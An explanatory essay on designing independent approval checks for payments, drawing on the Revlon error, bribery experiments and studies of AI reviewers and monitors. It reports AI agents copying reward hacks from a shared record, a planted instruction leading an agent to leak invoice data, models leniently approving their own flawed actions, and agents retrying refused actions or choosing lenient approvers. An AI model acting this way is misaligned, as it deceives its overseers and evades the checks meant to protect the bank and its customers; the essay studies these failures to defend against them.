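In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million, nearly all of it Citibank's own money. This paid off the loan, which wasn't due until 2023.

Three people had approved Citibank's transfer to Revlon's lenders. The bank's software could handle this payment only as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, so staff had to fill in three fields to divert the principal to an internal account. A contractor's employee in India filled in only one, a colleague checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. The trial court found that all three believed one field was enough. The principal went to the lenders, and those who had received about $500 million refused to return it. An appeal court ruled in Citibank's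 favour in September 2022.

The three approvers shared a false belief about the software, so their errors in this case were almost perfectly correlated. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank, but the approvers expected that because they intended to make an interest payment. Comparing the outgoing total with the interest due would have exposed the mistake immediately.

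### Two officials and one bribe

A four-eyes rule is also meant to deter fraud, but many fraudsters work with accomplices. KPMG analysed 750 fraudsters in 2016 and found that 62% had colluded, according to *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025).

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the rule with 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a client could offer a bribe to an official. The official could reject it, or accept it and then choose whether to do the client a favour. The favour earned the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or by a donation to charity.

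In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the favour.

Lone officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If the two officials had decided independently, and each had been as corruptible as a lone official, the rate should have fallen below 25%, to about 6% in the simplest case.

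Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at resisting the temptation to keep a bribe and do nothing in return, which would have discouraged further offers. Some lone officials who appeared honest may therefore have been cheating the briber. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others, and a veto helps only if someone wants to use it.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. Adding this person made no difference when the parties met once, but reduced bribes when they met repeatedly. The effect seems to depend on which side the second person is on. Neither experiment tested honest mistakes, and both of Schikora's officials shared in the proceeds, which a bank's approver normally wouldn't.

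Andrighetto and colleagues studied how cheaters find each other. They put 378 students in Rome into groups of six for 30 rounds. Each student ranked the others as possible partners and could sit out a round for a guaranteed 2 units. In each pair, one student rolled a die in private and reported the number, and then the partner did the same. If the reports matched, both earned that number. If the partner reported exactly one less, the partner took both amounts. A cheater therefore needed a partner who would lie to match a reported six but wouldn't report a five to take both amounts.

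When students saw only their current partner's last report, both partners reported a six in 9% to 12% of interactions. When they could see everyone's last report, labelled with a symbol for each person, the rate rose to 38.8%. Honest reporting would produce two sixes about 3% of the time. The groups that could see everyone's reports happened to include more students with experience of such experiments, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for that. A visible track record evidently helps dishonest people choose partners, much as it helps honest people.

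### Models that share mistakes

AI approvers may have learned the same errors, even though they don't take a share of a bribe. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

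Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A bank that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

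The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it isn't the r in the formula. A payment gets through when both models are wrong at the same time, and a bank would have to measure how often that happens on its own payments.

Having several models vote doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was sometimes outvoted. A four-eyes rule has an advantage over a vote because one dissenter can stop a payment. But if each of 15 models had a veto, they would also stop many legitimate payments.

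### A model reviewing its own work

The easiest second approver to set up is the same agent, asked afterwards whether its action was safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that this works badly. They had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. A model rated the same action either as a follow-up in the conversation where it had taken that action or in a new conversation.

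Models were more lenient when they judged their own actions in a follow-up message than in a new conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw that a planted instruction had led them to write. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help.

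Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation, so a fresh context removed most of it. The bank can easily apply this fix by opening a new session for the approver, even if both agents use one model. The bank should also test the approver on payments it prepared itself, because Khullar and colleagues found that models could look almost perfect when rating another model's work and noticeably worse when rating their own.

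### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Two agents with separate contexts may still learn from the same log of past decisions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified and forbade special treatment of the tests, such as making the program return the wrong answer to pass.

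When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, marked accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The team agents that cheated wrote original code rather than pasting in a teammate's answer.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that Vaid added rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

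Vaid offers two explanations for the spread: agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and the record shows them how to cheat. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, while the next agent could see from the cheat how to pass it. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method in the record. Suppose the example bank requires an extra check on payments above £10,000, and an agent splits a £15,000 invoice into two £7,500 payments. Refusing both stops that attempt, but every agent that reads the log of the refusal learns how to avoid the threshold. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

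Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. An approver that doubts a method should therefore say so before the first payment goes through.

Vaid's reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed. About a third of those agents cheated, but the reviewer let through fewer than 1% of cheats. Two copies of one model can evidently behave very differently when they have different jobs, so sharing a model doesn't by itself make r high, which is encouraging for a bank that can afford only one model.

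The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may not carry over to other work. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test that left no honest solution, a situation that an agent handling invoices rarely faces.

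### People who approve what agents do

Many organisations make a person the second approver, but an agent can produce requests faster than anyone can read them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused requests during a coding session. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was about to make that reviewer the default and so had a reason to welcome the result. The testers weren't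 risking their own files, but a bank clerk checking the 200th invoice of the day may not do much better.

The published counts also allow a rough test of independence. The person and the software both missed 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been 9.5%, so the correlation was only about 0.09. But the software alone missed 11.0%, so adding the person barely improved the result, because the person missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

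Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar weakness outside programming. In a simulated day, 113 people supervised an agent that took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones.

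Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though the study can't establish that. Some of the approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did.

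Human approval can fail as a check when people are tired of requests, rushed or poorly informed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and failures in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit or to meet a deadline.

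More diligent reviewers can also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't run the test that would have revealed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied widely. The bank therefore can't rely on an approver to say when a review is beyond his ability.

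An attacker could exploit all this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. At the example bank, a fraudster might send two hundred genuine small invoices before the forged one.

### Using a different model

The usual proposal for restoring independence is to have a model from another company do the second review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all of them, according to Song's logs. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

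The reviewers were still far from independent. Both missed the same 65 errors, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54 in common. This implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

It isn't clear that the difference between the models caused the improvement. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better on its own than the original model. The same-model reviews also varied widely from run to run, and Song couldn't check their records against the raw output. A capable second model probably helps, but a bank shouldn't choose a weak one just because it is different from the first.

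### Giving the approver different evidence

A second approver can't check much if it relies on the payments agent for its facts, even if it is a different model. Barings' head office had the same problem when it relied on Nick Leeson for information about his own trading.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

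They asked 80 volunteers to rule on 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four screens. A separate recorder, not the agent, supplied the history:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
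| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Linking the steps may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Better evidence also took twice as long to read as the short description, which matters when there are hundreds of payments to review.

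An AI approver can make better decisions when it doesn't see the other agent's argument. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps out most planted instructions. When Anthropic's engineers put the missing text back, the reviewer did worse at spotting actions that went too far.

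The reviewer still missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but gave too much weight to something that resembled permission. A bank's approver might similarly read "keep our suppliers happy" as authority to pay a disputed bill.

At the example bank, the approver should itself look up the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's account number. For most payments this doesn't threaten the information barrier, but the supporting documents for a fee to the lawyers working on the Harwick takeover would reveal the deal. For those payments, the bank needs an approver already above the wall, or it must accept a review that checks little beyond the amount.

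### Fixed rules and random audits

A fixed rule is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes, because it only compares the account number with the supplier's record and the amount with the order, without interpreting the invoice. Such a rule could have stopped the Revlon payment. Jing's gate applies the same idea to an agent's commands. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once.

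Hossain and colleagues tested a rule-based check that traced where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. With one agent, it reduced the share of harmful actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0% and blocked little legitimate work. In Yan's study, the "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, but people had chosen "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules.

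Rules can fail too. A rule that checks account numbers against the supplier's record will confirm a false number if a fraudster has changed the record, and so will an approver who consults the same record. A rule can also fail if a model is used to decide which actions it covers, because the model can misclassify them. When Yan had a model sort tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

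The evidence for random human audits is less direct. Vaid's audit notice reduced copying but left it at 68%, so the prospect of an audit may not deter agents much. An audit can still discover a pattern. Suppose auditors examine 5% of approved payments at random and recognise 80% of the bad ones they see. Each bad payment then has a 4% chance of discovery, and the chance of finding at least one out of 50 is:

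1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

Sampling alone would miss a single very large payment 96% of the time, so the bank should examine every large payment and sample the rest. Having few cases to review should help the auditors concentrate. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of individual requests, although people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

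The bank could also use planted cases to measure its approvers, as Anthropic did with its testers. It would send fake bad payments to both approvers and have software cancel them before any money moved. The bank could then estimate p for each approver and r for the pair. It would need well over a thousand cases to distinguish a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 2%.

### Who chooses the approver

An agent that can choose its approver may learn which one is lenient, even if nobody intends this. For example, an agent trained to complete payments could send more of them to the approver that refuses least. The experiment in Rome suggests how a public history of past behaviour could help, and a log of what each approver accepted would be such a history.

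The best evidence for removing the choice of approver comes from studies of people. In a 2004 experiment, Klaus Abbink gave bribers and officials new partners each round, and bribes were almost half as large as when the same pairs stayed together. Andrighetto and colleagues also cite a study in which participants could choose their partners, and both honest and dishonest people tried to stay with dishonest ones. It is still a guess whether AI agents behave this way, but random assignment costs a bank very little.

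The bank must also prevent an agent from trying again with someone else. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. If each approver catches 90% of bad payments independently, an agent that can ask five of them in turn will get a bad payment through 41% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Independence between approvers protects the bank only when all of them must agree. If any one approval is enough, independence works against the bank, because a refused agent can keep asking until one approver makes a mistake the others didn't. Anthropic's coding agent hands control back to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. That is sensible for code, where a blocked command often has a safe alternative, but a payment should go to a person the first time it is refused.
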